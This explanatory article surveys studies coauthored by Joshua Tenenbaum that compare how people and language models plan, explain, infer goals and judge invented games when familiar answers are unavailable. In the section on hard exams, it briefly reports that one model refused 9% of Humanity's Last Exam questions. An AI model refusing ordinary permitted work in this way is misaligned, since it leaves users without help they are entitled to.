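# Joshua Tenenbaum's coauthored studies of how language models reason in unfamiliar situations

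## What the studies ask and how they compare people with models

Joshua Tenenbaum is a professor of computational cognitive science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Tenenbaum's research is based on the view that people think by building structured models of the world and computing over them to explain what they see, imagine what might have happened instead or plan. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Tenenbaum described the aim as finding the general principles of human thinking, comparing them to aerodynamics, which lets engineers build planes without copying birds.

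In 2013, Tenenbaum, Peter Battaglia and Jessica Hamrick tested a computer system that predicts what stacked blocks will do, and its predictions correlated strongly with people's, according to MIT Technology Review's *Intelligent Machines*. The predictions stayed close to people's in further experiments, where the team made some blocks heavier than others, or jolted the table and asked which blocks would fall to the floor. Researchers call this kind of internal representation, which can be used for prediction and planning, a world model. Tenenbaum and colleagues often write world models as probabilistic programs, meaning code that describes how uncertain quantities depend on one another, so that a computer can infer some from others. A program about blocks might describe how weight and the force of a jolt affect what falls. A computer can then use the weights to work out the likely result,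 or use the result to work out which blocks were probably heavy.

Since 2022 Tenenbaum has coauthored a series of studies that give people and large language models (LLMs) the same unfamiliar problems. LLMs are neural networks trained on very large collections of writing to predict the next piece of text. Tenenbaum was the senior author on some of the studies and one of many authors on others.

### Does learning language amount to learning to think?

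In *Structured, flexible, and robust*, the first study in the series, Collins, Wong and colleagues (2022) asked how much of human-like thinking a system can capture by learning only the statistical patterns of language, and they set out two answers.

The older view comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued in 1975 for a "language of thought". He held that people think by manipulating structured representations in an internal system of symbols, and that a language such as English maps those representations onto sounds and text. On this view, a child who learns English is learning to express thoughts, and English at most helps the child learn to think. The view easily explains how people can think about situations nobody has met before. Someone who can represent a sofa, a roof and one thing resting on another can represent a sofa on a roof, even if people rarely mention one.

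LLMs strengthened the case for the opposite answer, which Collins and colleagues sum up as "all you need is language". Predicting the next word well often requires knowing something about the subject. For example, a system will complete a sentence about a dropped glass better if it has learned something about glass and falling. By 2022 other researchers had proposed treating physical reasoning, planning and even mathematics as forms of text prediction. On this view, learning to think takes little more than learning the statistics of language, or at most the hidden structure needed to find the most probable next word.

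The two positions are harder to separate than they first look, because a defender of the language-only view can grant that thinking requires a world model and still hold that a network acquires one from text. Familiar problems cannot decide the matter, since a system that has stored the common answers and a system that works answers out will both do well on them. Unfamiliar problems can at least provide evidence against one side, so the experiments rely on them. Collins and colleagues favoured a middle position, a hybrid model in which an LLM translates a problem into a formal program and a separate algorithm solves it.

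The models tested have changed a good deal since 2022. The 2022 team tested GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, with few-shot prompting, which means putting some worked examples in the model's input before a new question. Many later models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and vision-language models take images as well as text. A reasoning model is an LLM with further training in working through long chains of thought. Developers usually reward it for reaching correct answers, so it has learned from more than the statistics of text. Its success on an unfamiliar problem is therefore weaker evidence for the language-only view than the same success by GPT-3 would have been.

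### Making a problem unfamiliar

A problem is out of distribution for a system when it is unlike the examples in the system's training data, so the system can't solve it by recalling familiar answers alone. This is a matter of degree. For example, a request to get a sofa onto a roof uses ordinary words in a rare combination.

Outsiders can seldom establish that a problem is unfamiliar to a model, because the developers of leading models do not disclose their training data. Standard psychological tests are especially doubtful as unfamiliar problems. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, give the example of the Sally-Anne test, which developmental psychologists use to find out when children grasp that another person can hold a false belief. Its well-known items and their expected answers are likely to be in the text that developers collect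 from the web. A model may therefore have been trained on many descriptions of the test, while a child who passes has probably never read about it.

One indirect way to check whether a model saw an experiment in training is to test whether it recognises the material. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 258 published experiments on commonsense reasoning and ran them on 50 LLMs. They also showed models the materials of an experiment, without internet access, and asked for the title of the paper it came from. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro named 29 of 175 titles exactly, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 named five. The closeness of Gemini's guesses to the right titles was not significantly correlated with how closely its answers matched those of the human participants (correlation 0.108). This is mildly reassuring but does not rule out contamination, since a model could learn an experiment's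 text without retaining the title.

Writing new problems is safer, and the studies do it in four ways. Collins and colleagues forbade common answers, so that a person or model might have to plan how to cool down in a heat wave without an air conditioner. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, invented situations and asked for judgments about them. Other teams invented board games that nobody had played. The most recent experiments hide the rules, and the player has to discover them by playing. A model can still use most of its background knowledge when an answer is forbidden, but a game with hidden rules gives it no description to match against remembered text. None of these methods gives permanent protection, because new problems can enter the training data of later models once researchers publish them.

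### How good an answer is, and how human

The studies measure both how good an answer is and how closely it matches what people say. Ying and colleagues similarly distinguish "human-level" intelligence, which means equalling or beating human accuracy, from "human-like" intelligence, which means showing similar errors, uncertainty and spread of opinion. A program that solves mathematics problems by methods no person would use can be human-level without being human-like, while one that errs as people do can be human-like even if it scores lower.

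Robustness, which belongs with the first yardstick, is how little performance falls when a problem becomes less familiar. Suppose judges rate plans on a 7-point scale. People's plans average 6 for familiar problems and 5 for unfamiliar ones, while a model's plans average 5 and 3. The model is worse than people in both conditions. It is also less robust, because its average falls by two points and people's falls by one. A model whose average fell from 5 to 4 would still be worse than people, but equally robust.

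Statisticians call the extra loss an interaction, here (5 − 3) − (6 − 5) = 1 point. Collins and colleagues tested for it with a regression that lets the effect of the harder condition differ between people and the model, while accounting for differences in how strict the judges were and how hard the problems were. This measure can make a weak model look robust, because a model that already scores close to 1, the bottom of the scale, has almost no room to fall.

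Many questions, such as how much blame a person deserves for an accident that several people helped to cause, have no best answer that judges could rate. For these, the researchers use the second yardstick and compare the model's judgments with people's, usually by R², the share of variation in one set of judgments that another set accounts for. R² runs from 0 to 1, and Wu and colleagues compute it by squaring the ordinary correlation between average human answers and average model answers.

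If people's average ratings of four situations are 2, 3, 5 and 6, a model that answers 1, 2, 4 and 5 gets an R² of 1, because its answers are all one point low but rise and fall exactly as people's do. A model that answers 3, 5, 3 and 5 gets only 0.1, although its average is the same as people's. R² therefore measures agreement about which situations deserve higher ratings, and by how much relative to one another, and a constant shift doesn't affect it.

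Averages can also hide disagreement. If half the participants answer 1 and half answer 7, a model that always answers 4 matches the average, even though no participant gave that answer. Wu and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the distance between the spread of human answers and the spread of a model's answers, where 0 is a perfect match. Because a model's answers vary little when it is asked the same question repeatedly, they asked each model to state the spread it expected.

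An R² of 1 would be an unfair target for a model, because people differ and a limited sample of them gives noisy averages. Researchers usually estimate the best fit a model can be expected to reach, called the split-half ceiling, by dividing the participants at random into two halves and measuring how well one half's answers predict the other's. Wu and colleagues averaged over 100 random splits. They also applied the Spearman–Brown correction, because each half has fewer people than the full sample and so gives noisier averages. In its standard form, the correction turns a correlation r between halves into 2r/(1 + r), so 0.8 becomes about 0.89.

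On text experiments, the corrected ceiling was an R² of 0.93, and the best model reached 0.59. On video, the figures were 0.92 and 0.43. Faulty data do not seem to explain the gap. When the team reran 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, the new human averages matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A model whose answers differ from people's might be reasoning better than they do. Wu and colleagues checked for this in the 11 experiments whose papers reported accuracy. People averaged 0.79 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the better Gemini did relative to people, the more closely its answers matched theirs. Eleven experiments are weak evidence for a general rule, but many of the others concern blame, permissibility or what a sentence means, where it is hard to say what would count as reasoning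 better than people.

Existing answer keys can't replace human data on such questions. Ying and colleagues had 117 people answer items from nine common AI benchmarks and found that their responses agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time on average. On a task about recognising supportive remarks, agreement was 45%, below the 50% that guessing would give, so a model with a perfect score on that task would answer quite differently from the people it was supposed to resemble.

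Neither measure shows how a system reaches its answers. Ying and colleagues accept that a machine might make human-like judgments using internal representations nothing like a person's, so a close match is at most indirect evidence that a model has a human-like world model.

### Why hard exams are a different test

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions with short, checkable answers. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium wanted a harder test because LLMs already scored above 90% on popular older ones. They described the exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, published in *Nature* in January 2026. The same month, Katherine Collins, joint first author of the 2022 study, and Tenenbaum published a comment on the exam in *Nature*, titled "Expert-level test is a head-scratcher for AI".

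Models score much higher on Humanity's Last Exam than they did in early 2025, when *Humanity's Last Exam*, by Phan and colleagues, reported a best score of 8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later reached 53% in independent testing, despite refusing 9% of the questions, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 74.2% with tools in November 2026, a figure that accompanied Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

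Tools such as web search and code execution account for some of that rise. Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to a page of its test results also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. The testers blocked web pages known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had evidently looked it up. If tools add a similar eight points to Fable 5.2's score, most of the rise from 8% has another cause.

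Tenenbaum and colleagues do not treat expert-level exams as a test of human-like thinking, however high the scores. Ying and colleagues exclude research-level mathematics and other tests at the frontier of expertise from their recommendations, because the goal there is to be right, and copying human errors could even be a drawback. These tests also give little basis for comparing people with models, since most people could answer hardly any of the questions, and a wrong answer may show only that the person never studied the subject. A new board game puts people and models on more equal terms, because neither can have learned it beforehand.

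Unpublished expert questions are arguably out of distribution too, and many take real reasoning, so the rise to 74.2% is strong evidence of growing ability by the first measure. It is a poor guide to the second. Wu and colleagues plotted their 50 models by release date, from April 2024 to April 2026, and found that scores on standard science, mathematics and coding tests climbed almost to the maximum while the match with human judgments rose much more slowly. They suggest that current training suits problems with checkable answers, for which developers can generate many examples and reward correct solutions automatically. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they compared finished models and did not vary the training.

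## Plans and explanations when the usual answers are forbidden

Collins and colleagues tested how people and GPT-3 handle unfamiliar problems by starting with everyday requests and ruling out the usual answers. They wrote 28 goals, ranging from cleaning the dirty dishes to removing plaque from a lion's teeth, and asked for a plan for each. They also wrote 28 puzzles about events, each giving a cause and its usual effect, and asked why the effect might not follow. For example, they asked why a piano might not shatter after falling from a skyscraper.

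### Banning the common answers

The team recruited 240 people online and gave each person seven prompts, either all goals or all puzzles. Every prompt received ten human answers in each of three conditions. In the unrestricted condition, people could answer however they liked. An annotator then listed the concrete nouns in their answers, such as "soap" and "sponge". One new group could not use the most common noun, and another could not use any of the listed nouns.

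When people could clean the dishes however they liked, they suggested warm water, soap and a sponge, or a dishwasher. Soap was the most common noun in their answers, so the next group could not use it. Their suggestions included baking soda and very hot water. The last group could not use anything on a list that included soap, water, a sponge and a dishwasher. One person chose cleaning wipes and paper towels, another chose a rag, and a third planned to heat the stove and use tongs to sterilise the dishes.

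GPT-3 received the same prompts, each preceded by 12 or 15 examples from the same condition with answers written by people. For the dishes, GPT-3's answers included soap and water when nothing was banned, bleach or vinegar when soap was banned, and a paper towel held in place by a rubber band when the whole list was banned.

Collins and colleagues collected 30 GPT-3 answers per prompt. They asked 370 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how plausible it was that a human had written each answer, and discarded answers that scored 2 or less. They did not screen the human answers this way, so the screening probably helped GPT-3. Another 393 people then rated how good the human answers and the remaining GPT-3 answers were, again from 1 to 7. For each prompt, a rater saw ten human answers and ten from GPT-3 in shuffled order, without being told which were which.

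### People did better and lost less

Human answers scored higher than GPT-3's in every condition, for both plans and explanations. GPT-3's ratings also fell further than people's with each added restriction. The restrictions affected people too, although the evidence was weaker for plans (p = 0.03) than for explanations (p < 0.001). Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the restrictions had no effect.

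In one example from Collins and colleagues, a person proposed getting a sofa onto a roof by building a wooden ramp with a platform every five feet, and raters gave this plan an average of 5.0. They gave 2.7 to a GPT-3 plan that involved cutting the bottom off the sofa and breaking the windows to get it through. But GPT-3 could also do well. Asked why plants had survived without watering, it suggested that they were genetically modified. This answer scored 5.3, slightly above one person's suggestion that they were cacti.

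GPT-3's plans also fell further behind human plans as the goals became rarer. Participants had rated how often people try to achieve each goal. The team found no such effect for explanations, where rarity is harder to define because a rare event can still have a very reliable effect.

GPT-3 also made mistakes about how physical things behave. In one explanation, blue dye did not show up on a carpet because the carpet was white. In another, a person fell without scraping their knees because their trousers were made of paper. The team found these examples by reading the answers and did not count how often people made similar mistakes.

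Collins and colleagues concluded that GPT-3's apparent reasoning gets much worse when a problem needs an answer outside the most predictable language. The ratings are consistent with this, but they measure how good an answer seems to a reader. Nobody tried to carry out the plans, and a detailed plan might impress raters more than a short one that works. The team named accuracy, coherence and concision as factors that future work should separate.

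The team also assumed that its restrictions made the problems new to GPT-3. It took the banned nouns from a few people's answers (for plans, only the first four to seven people who saw each goal) and did not check them against GPT-3's training data. Cleaning with vinegar or baking soda is common household advice, so "without using soap" may have been a familiar restriction. The long lists of banned nouns probably ruled out more of the familiar answers.

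GPT-3 may also have struggled to obey the bans. According to the notes that accompany their code, Collins and colleagues used a version without instruction fine-tuning, the further training that teaches a model to do what users ask. That version had to infer from the examples that it should avoid the listed nouns. Some of its losses may reflect poor instruction-following instead of poor planning, and counting the banned nouns in its answers would help to separate the two. The result for unusual goals also helps, because a goal can be unusual without a ban.

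### From a sentence to a formal plan

The second part of the study tests a possible remedy. Collins and colleagues built a hybrid model called "parse-and-solve", which uses the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal language that planning researchers have used since the 1990s. A PDDL description lists the objects, the facts true at the start, the facts that must be true at the end, and the available actions. For each action, it gives what must be true beforehand and what the action changes.

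The team generated 100 problems about stacking objects on a table, so that a computer could check whether each plan worked. Every problem came in three versions. The easiest version set a goal for one household object, and the two harder versions added one or four requirements involving unlikely objects, such as a meteorite or corduroy trousers.

In one problem, a notebook lies on a writing pad, a tissue box lies on the notebook, and a tablet lies on the table. The goal is to have nothing on the notebook. The hybrid deals with such a problem in four steps:

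1. Codex, a version of GPT-3 with further training on computer code, translates the English into PDDL after seeing three examples. In common PDDL notation, the goal becomes `(clear notebook)`, and one of the starting facts is `(on tissue-box notebook)`.
2. The planner, an ordinary search program, works out which actions are possible. It can move the tissue box because nothing is on top of it, but it cannot yet move the notebook.
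3. The planner tries sequences of actions until it finds one that makes the goal true. In this case, moving the tissue box to the table is enough.
4. A simulator carries out the plan and records whether it succeeded.

For comparison, the team asked an LLM called GPT-Neo to write whole plans in English, also after three examples. For the notebook problem, it proposed moving the tablet onto the notebook, the opposite of what the goal required. The hybrid solved significantly more problems in all three versions, and GPT-Neo solved none of the problems with four added requirements.

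In the abstract of the 2022 paper, Collins and colleagues describe the hybrid as adapting more robustly to unfamiliar problems. Their data don't show this by their own measure of robustness. Both systems did worse as the requirements grew, with no significant difference in how much they declined. Collins and colleagues suggested that GPT-Neo had hit the bottom of the scale. They also considered a less favourable explanation, that Codex had trouble translating the harder sentences. The results support the claim that the hybrid was better at every level, but leave open whether it was more robust.

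It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from the planner. The two systems used different LLMs, Codex in the hybrid and GPT-Neo in the comparison. The researchers also gave the planner the rules of the stacking world, while GPT-Neo had to pick them up from three examples. Collins and colleagues acknowledged that their model did not explain how a system might learn such rules.

A fairer comparison uses the same LLM with and without formal planning. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) includes one with GPT-5-mini, a much later OpenAI model, on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The model solved 73% of the problems alone and 91% as part of a system that translates problems into PDDL for a formal planner. The system also uses several LLM agents, so the planner may not account for the whole gain, but the result makes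 it more plausible that formal planning contributed to the hybrid's success in 2022.

### LLMs that write planning programs

A year later, Tenenbaum and his coauthors gave an LLM a larger role. In *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models* (Silver, Dan et al., 2023), they asked GPT-4 to write a Python program that could solve every problem of a given type. They gave it the PDDL rules and two example problems. Software then ran the program on a few practice problems and reported any errors, which GPT-4 had up to four chances to fix.

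The programs solved all the test problems about hiking across a map, 90% of those about delivering newspapers and 80% of those about ferrying cars. They solved only 10% in Spanner, where an agent collects spanners along a corridor and uses them to tighten nuts. GPT-4 often treated the corridor as two-way, although the agent could not walk back. In Miconic, which involves lifts in several buildings, the programs solved 1%.

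The strongest evidence on unfamiliar tasks comes from a type of problem the team had just invented, so GPT-4 could not have seen it in training. The task was to stack items in a box without putting anything on a lighter item. GPT-4's programs solved 60% of these problems on average, while the earlier program-writing methods the team tested solved none.

However, GPT-4 relied heavily on the words in the descriptions. When Silver and colleagues replaced meaningful names with labels such as "predicate1", success fell from 90% to 10% on newspaper delivery and from 60% to zero on the new box problem. Clear names would help a human programmer too, but the problems can be solved from the rules alone.

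LLMs have since become much better at this. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6-Sol to write planning programs and prove that they always work. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepted the proofs for 12 of the 13 problem types. The researchers supplied a formal description of the problems each program had to cover, and the model started from strategies LLMs had produced in earlier work. The proofs offer much stronger assurance than a high test score because they cover infinitely many possible problems.

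### Planning without a separate solver

Newer LLMs can also solve hard planning problems directly. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems of eight types and gave them to LLMs in PDDL, without any tools. They then repeated the test with every meaningful name replaced by a random string. For comparison, they ran conventional planners, including Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

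| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of 45 block-stacking problems, and Scorpion Maidu solved 29. The largest had 477 blocks, whereas the problems in the 2022 study had four objects. Gemini also solved all 45 Spanner problems, where the task was to find a plan for each one rather than write a general program.

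Like the 2022 bans, random names remove familiar cues, but they leave the problem unchanged. With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 6% fewer problems, and DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model, solved 41% fewer. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised block-stacking anyway, so memory may have helped. It never recognised four of the other problem types, yet the number of those it solved fell only from 141 to 134. This is good evidence that it can plan without recalling a familiar puzzle.

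In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), the model QwQ-32B typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of intermediate reasoning to solve a disguised block-stacking problem. Corrêa and colleagues point out that conventional planners usually need only seconds on a single processor core, so there is still a practical case for using planners for formal problems.

These results undercut the idea that an LLM needs a separate solver to plan well. They offer less support for the view that learning language is enough, because the models that made the big gains had further training in reasoning. Corrêa and colleagues think this training probably explains the improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.

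Results from older models fit that explanation. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) evaluated models chosen because they lacked this training, including GPT-4o, on problems described in English. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable problems when it wrote a complete plan before acting. When models acted one step at a time, the best result was 40%, and most failures came from attempting an action that the rules did not allow. The models recognised impossible problems in fewer than 10% of attempts. Asking them to reason in more elaborate ways made less difference than choosing a better model.

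Reasoning models can also plan less well when the structure of a problem changes. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave Gemini 3 Pro problems that required digging certain blocks out of many towers and stacking them. It found the shortest possible plan for some problems with more than 100 such blocks, while LAMA, a conventional planner, failed or produced increasingly long plans from about 25. The researchers then put two of the needed blocks in each tower, so that the model could no longer treat the towers separately. It still solved about 58% of the problems, but the share with the shortest possible plan fell from 21% to 10%. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that the model had learned an efficient strategy for the simpler arrangement and switched to a cruder one when that strategy no longer applied.

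AI models also proved open mathematical conjectures in 2026. These results rule out the broad claim that LLMs only repeat familiar reasoning.

### Improvising with everyday objects

It is less clear how much LLMs have improved at problems like those in the first part of the 2022 study, such as cleaning dishes without soap or water. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of its goals and puzzles with a reasoning model. The closest evidence comes from tests of whether LLMs can put ordinary objects to unusual uses.

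*MacGyver* (2023) is a collection of more than 1,600 such problems, named after a television hero known for improvised gadgets. The problems were difficult for both people and LLMs. People did well on familiar tasks but struggled when they lacked specialist knowledge. LLMs attempted a wider range of problems but proposed physically impossible actions, much as GPT-3 had in 2022.

*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested ten more recent LLMs, which had similar trouble. The models had to choose an object for an unusual job and identify the part and physical property that made it suitable. A key can open a sealed box, for example, because its tip is rigid and sharp. The models often chose a plausible object, but performance dropped by more than 60% when they also had to identify the right part or property. Models from the GPT-5 family, which are strong at logical reasoning, did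 worse than the smaller Qwen3-32B at finding new uses for tools.

Prompting the model to reason more carefully did not help much either. In a preliminary test on 100 MacGyver problems, Qian and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini to list the available objects, break them into parts and consider their physical properties. The average feasibility of its solutions, as rated by another LLM on a 5-point scale, rose only from 3.44 to 3.52.

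The low scores on the main test may be partly due to how the team made the test. An automated process, assisted by an LLM, produced the list of objects, parts and uses behind the correct answers. A model that finds a workable use that isn't on the list could lose credit for an answer a human judge would accept.

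## Judging invented situations and games

Three studies that Tenenbaum coauthored between 2023 and 2025 compare models' judgments about new situations with people's rather than with a fixed answer key.

### Guessing which trophy someone wants

For *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023) wrote 18 short stories about Alice, a contestant on an obstacle course with a gold, a silver and a bronze trophy. In most stories, locked doors block some trophies and keys lie around the course. The reader learns that Alice has picked up a key or walked a few steps, then rates from 1 to 7 how likely she is to want each trophy. The team recruited 46 people and excluded six who rarely agreed with the majority.

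NIPE is a hybrid model that builds on the 2022 parse-and-solve system. GPT-3.5 translates the story into a formal description of the course, its rules and Alice's actions. A planner then works out the cheapest route to each trophy, and the hybrid asks how probable Alice's actions would be if she wanted that one:

P(trophy | actions) ∝ P(trophy) × P(actions | trophy)

The first term on the right favours nearby trophies. The second assumes that Alice usually moves efficiently but sometimes doesn't.

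In one story, the gold trophy is two steps east of Alice, the silver is three steps south and the bronze is five steps south. Alice walks four steps south. Bronze is the least likely goal at first because it is the farthest away, but her fourth step suggests she wants it, since she would have stopped after three steps if she wanted the silver. People and NIPE both favoured bronze, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured silver when asked directly.

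Across all the stories, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.93 for NIPE, 0.66 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's ratings matched people's well when any key opened any door, or when keys opened doors of their own colour. The match was moderate in stories about walking, and close to zero when a key opened only doors of a different colour. In one such story, GPT-4 wrote that Alice's yellow key would get her through a yellow door, which the rules didn't allow. GPT-3.5's ratings correlated negatively with people's on these stories. NIPE's correlated strongly with people's on all four types.

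GPT-3.5 could therefore translate stories that it could not reason about well by itself. However, the researchers gave NIPE a planner, a model of how contestants behave and examples of correct translations, while the LLMs that answered directly received only the instructions written for human participants. The team did not test those LLMs with a chain of thought.

### Writing a program for each story

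NIPE works only for stories about things its designers planned for. If Alice had sprained her ankle, NIPE could not have represented the injury. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* describes a hybrid meant to remove this limit by writing a new program for each story.

Wong, Collins and colleagues tested it on "Model Olympics", a set of stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Each story gives the results of a few matches and comes with eight questions. Three are about how strong particular athletes are, three are about how hard they tried in a particular match (or how accurately they shot, in biathlon), and two are about who would win a new match. Participants clicked five times on a scale for each question so they could show how unsure they were.

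| Experiment | People judging | Stories | What readers learn about the sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 18 | Which qualities matter, how they vary and how they decide a match |
| 2 | 80 | 18 | Which qualities matter, with few details |
| 3 | 20 | 9 | The same as in Experiment 2, plus a new detail about an athlete |

For Experiment 3, another 20 people acted as sports commentators and wrote details that would change the odds of an upcoming match. One wrote that an athlete's energy drink had just kicked in, and another that an athlete had pulled a shoulder muscle. The team chose nine of the 81 comments. These details make a familiar kind of problem less familiar, as the banned words did in 2022, but this time people outside the research team wrote them.

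The hybrid, which the team calls a Model Synthesis Architecture, handles a story in four steps:

1. Llama-3.1-70B, an LLM from Meta, translates the match results and questions into code. The code can mention quantities such as effort before the program defines them.
2. The LLM writes down relevant background knowledge in English, for example that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and lists which quantities depend on which. It produces eight versions and keeps the one it scores highest.
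3. The LLM turns this description into a probabilistic program. One program multiplied an athlete's pulling strength by 1.3 after an energy drink. Another multiplied it by 0.7 after a shoulder injury.
4. The computer runs the program many times, drawing each athlete's strength and effort at random. It discards the runs that contradict the reported results and takes its answers from the rest.

The team ran the whole process ten times per story to simulate ten participants. For comparison, the same Llama model answered the questions without a program, either directly or after a chain of thought.

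### How much one loss should matter

In all three experiments, the hybrid's average judgments generally matched people's about as closely as one half of the participants matched the other half. Llama alone usually matched people's judgments less well, even with a chain of thought. The gap was largest in Experiment 3, though that was also the smallest experiment.

The gap was also wider for canoe racing than for tug-of-war. The two sports work in almost the same way in these stories, but psychologists had published similar tug-of-war problems for years, so Llama may have learned from them. This fits the idea that LLMs match people less well on unfamiliar problems. The biathlon result fits it less well, because Llama alone matched people about as well as the hybrid did on what the team had meant to be the least familiar sport. Wong and colleagues suggest that the participants' own unfamiliarity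 with biathlon may explain this, but they did not test it.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a probabilistic program treats a surprising result. Suppose an athlete is equally likely to be strong or weak, and tries hard in 90% of matches. The chance of winning is 0.9 for a strong athlete who tries hard and 0.2 in every other case. A strong athlete then wins with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83, and a weak one with probability 0.2.

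The athlete wins four matches. The probability of "strong" rises from 0.5 to

0.83⁴ / (0.83⁴ + 0.2⁴) ≈ 0.997.

Then the athlete loses one. A strong athlete loses with probability 0.17 and a weak one with probability 0.8, so the probability of "strong" becomes

(0.83⁴ × 0.17) / (0.83⁴ × 0.17 + 0.2⁴ × 0.8) ≈ 0.984.

The loss barely changes the estimate of strength because the athlete may not have tried hard in that match. The probability of that explanation rises from 0.10 to about 0.46, while the chance of winning the next match falls only from 0.83 to 0.82. These answers are consistent with one another because they all come from the same program. If the loss had been the athlete's only match, the probability that the athlete is strong would have been just 0.18.

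Llama often gave a single loss too much weight. In one canoe-racing story, an athlete's teams usually lost to teams that included a particular rival but beat them once. People judged the athlete weaker than average, while Llama rated the athlete as particularly strong and predicted a win over the rival's team. Wong and colleagues found this pattern by looking through examples and call their analysis tentative.

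The hybrid did not fully match people's answers either. People tended to cluster their clicks around a few values, while the hybrid spread its probability more smoothly. Its simulated participants also differed from one another less than real people sometimes did.

### Would a stronger LLM need the program?

Llama-3.1-70B was not a reasoning model. Wong and colleagues expect reasoning models to do better on these stories, but also to write better programs if they replaced Llama in the hybrid. This experiment can't show which improvement would be larger. The team kept the full set of stories private so that they would stay out of training data, which makes it harder for others to test newer models on them.

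The comparison also favoured the hybrid because the hybrid's prompts included complete programs for the other two sports, whereas Llama on its own received only the instructions for participants and the story. Some of the hybrid's advantage may therefore come from the researchers' examples. Giving Llama worked answers for the other sports would help to show how much.

The examples also limited what the hybrid could invent. It struggled with comments such as one that an athlete was fast until rolling an ankle in match 4, because its programs did not represent the order of events properly. It handled such comments only after the researchers added an example and ready-made code for "before" and "after". This weakens the claim that the hybrid can build whatever model a new situation needs, since people had to supply a basic concept.

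### Is this game fair?

The third study, *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), did test reasoning models. The researchers asked people and LLMs to judge 121 board games without playing them. The games, most of them new, are variations on noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) with different boards and rules. In some, the player who completes a row loses, and in others, only one player may win with a diagonal row.

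The human judgments come from a companion study, *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). In it, 238 people judged how fair the games were and another 246 judged how much fun they would be. Both groups saw only the rules and an empty board.

To measure fairness, the team asked for the probability of a draw, *d*, and the probability that the first player would win if there was no draw, *p*. These give the first player's expected payoff:

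payoff = (1 − *d*)(2*p* − 1)

The payoff runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. With a 50% chance of a draw and a 60% chance of winning otherwise, the payoff is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1, a slight advantage. A payoff of 0 can mean either an even contest or a certain draw.

For 78 of the games, the team could estimate what would happen if both players played perfectly. People's average judgments had an R² of 0.62 with these estimates. GPT-4 with a chain of thought reached 0.38, about the same as a program that simulated players making random moves. Reasoning models did better, with o1 reaching 0.50, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.66, o3 0.71 and GPT-5 0.82.

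OpenAI's models also agreed more closely with people from GPT-4 to o1 to o3, and o3 approached the split-half ceiling of 0.82. GPT-5 agreed with people less than o3 did, although its judgments were closer to perfect play.

### When a better answer is less human

In one game, for example, three in a row wins on a 5×5 board, but the first player cannot win diagonally. People's average estimate of the first player's payoff was about 0, perhaps because the restriction seemed to cancel the advantage of going first. In fact, the first player can always win by starting in the centre and then placing a second piece beside it in whichever direction leaves both ends of the row open, since the opponent can block only one end.

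GPT-5's average answer was −0.29 with little reasoning, 0.49 with a medium amount and 1.00 with a lot. The last answer is correct and also the furthest from people's answers.

Across the 78 games, people's judgments match the results of perfect play with an R² of only 0.62. A model that always knew those results would therefore match people no more closely than that, so a model that keeps getting more accurate must eventually become less human-like.

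The same pattern appears in simple game-playing programs, whose methods are fully known. Collins and colleagues built an "Intuitive Gamer" to model how a beginner thinks. It looks only one move ahead and gives higher scores to moves that extend its own row, block its opponent's or lie near the centre. It usually chooses a high-scoring move, but not always the highest. To judge a game, it simulates about six matches and averages the results. The "Expert Gamer" looks about five moves ahead, and Monte Carlo tree search explores thousands of possible continuations.

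| Program | R² with perfect play (78 games) | R² with people (121 games) |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Intuitive Gamer | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Expert Gamer | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.89 | 0.60 |

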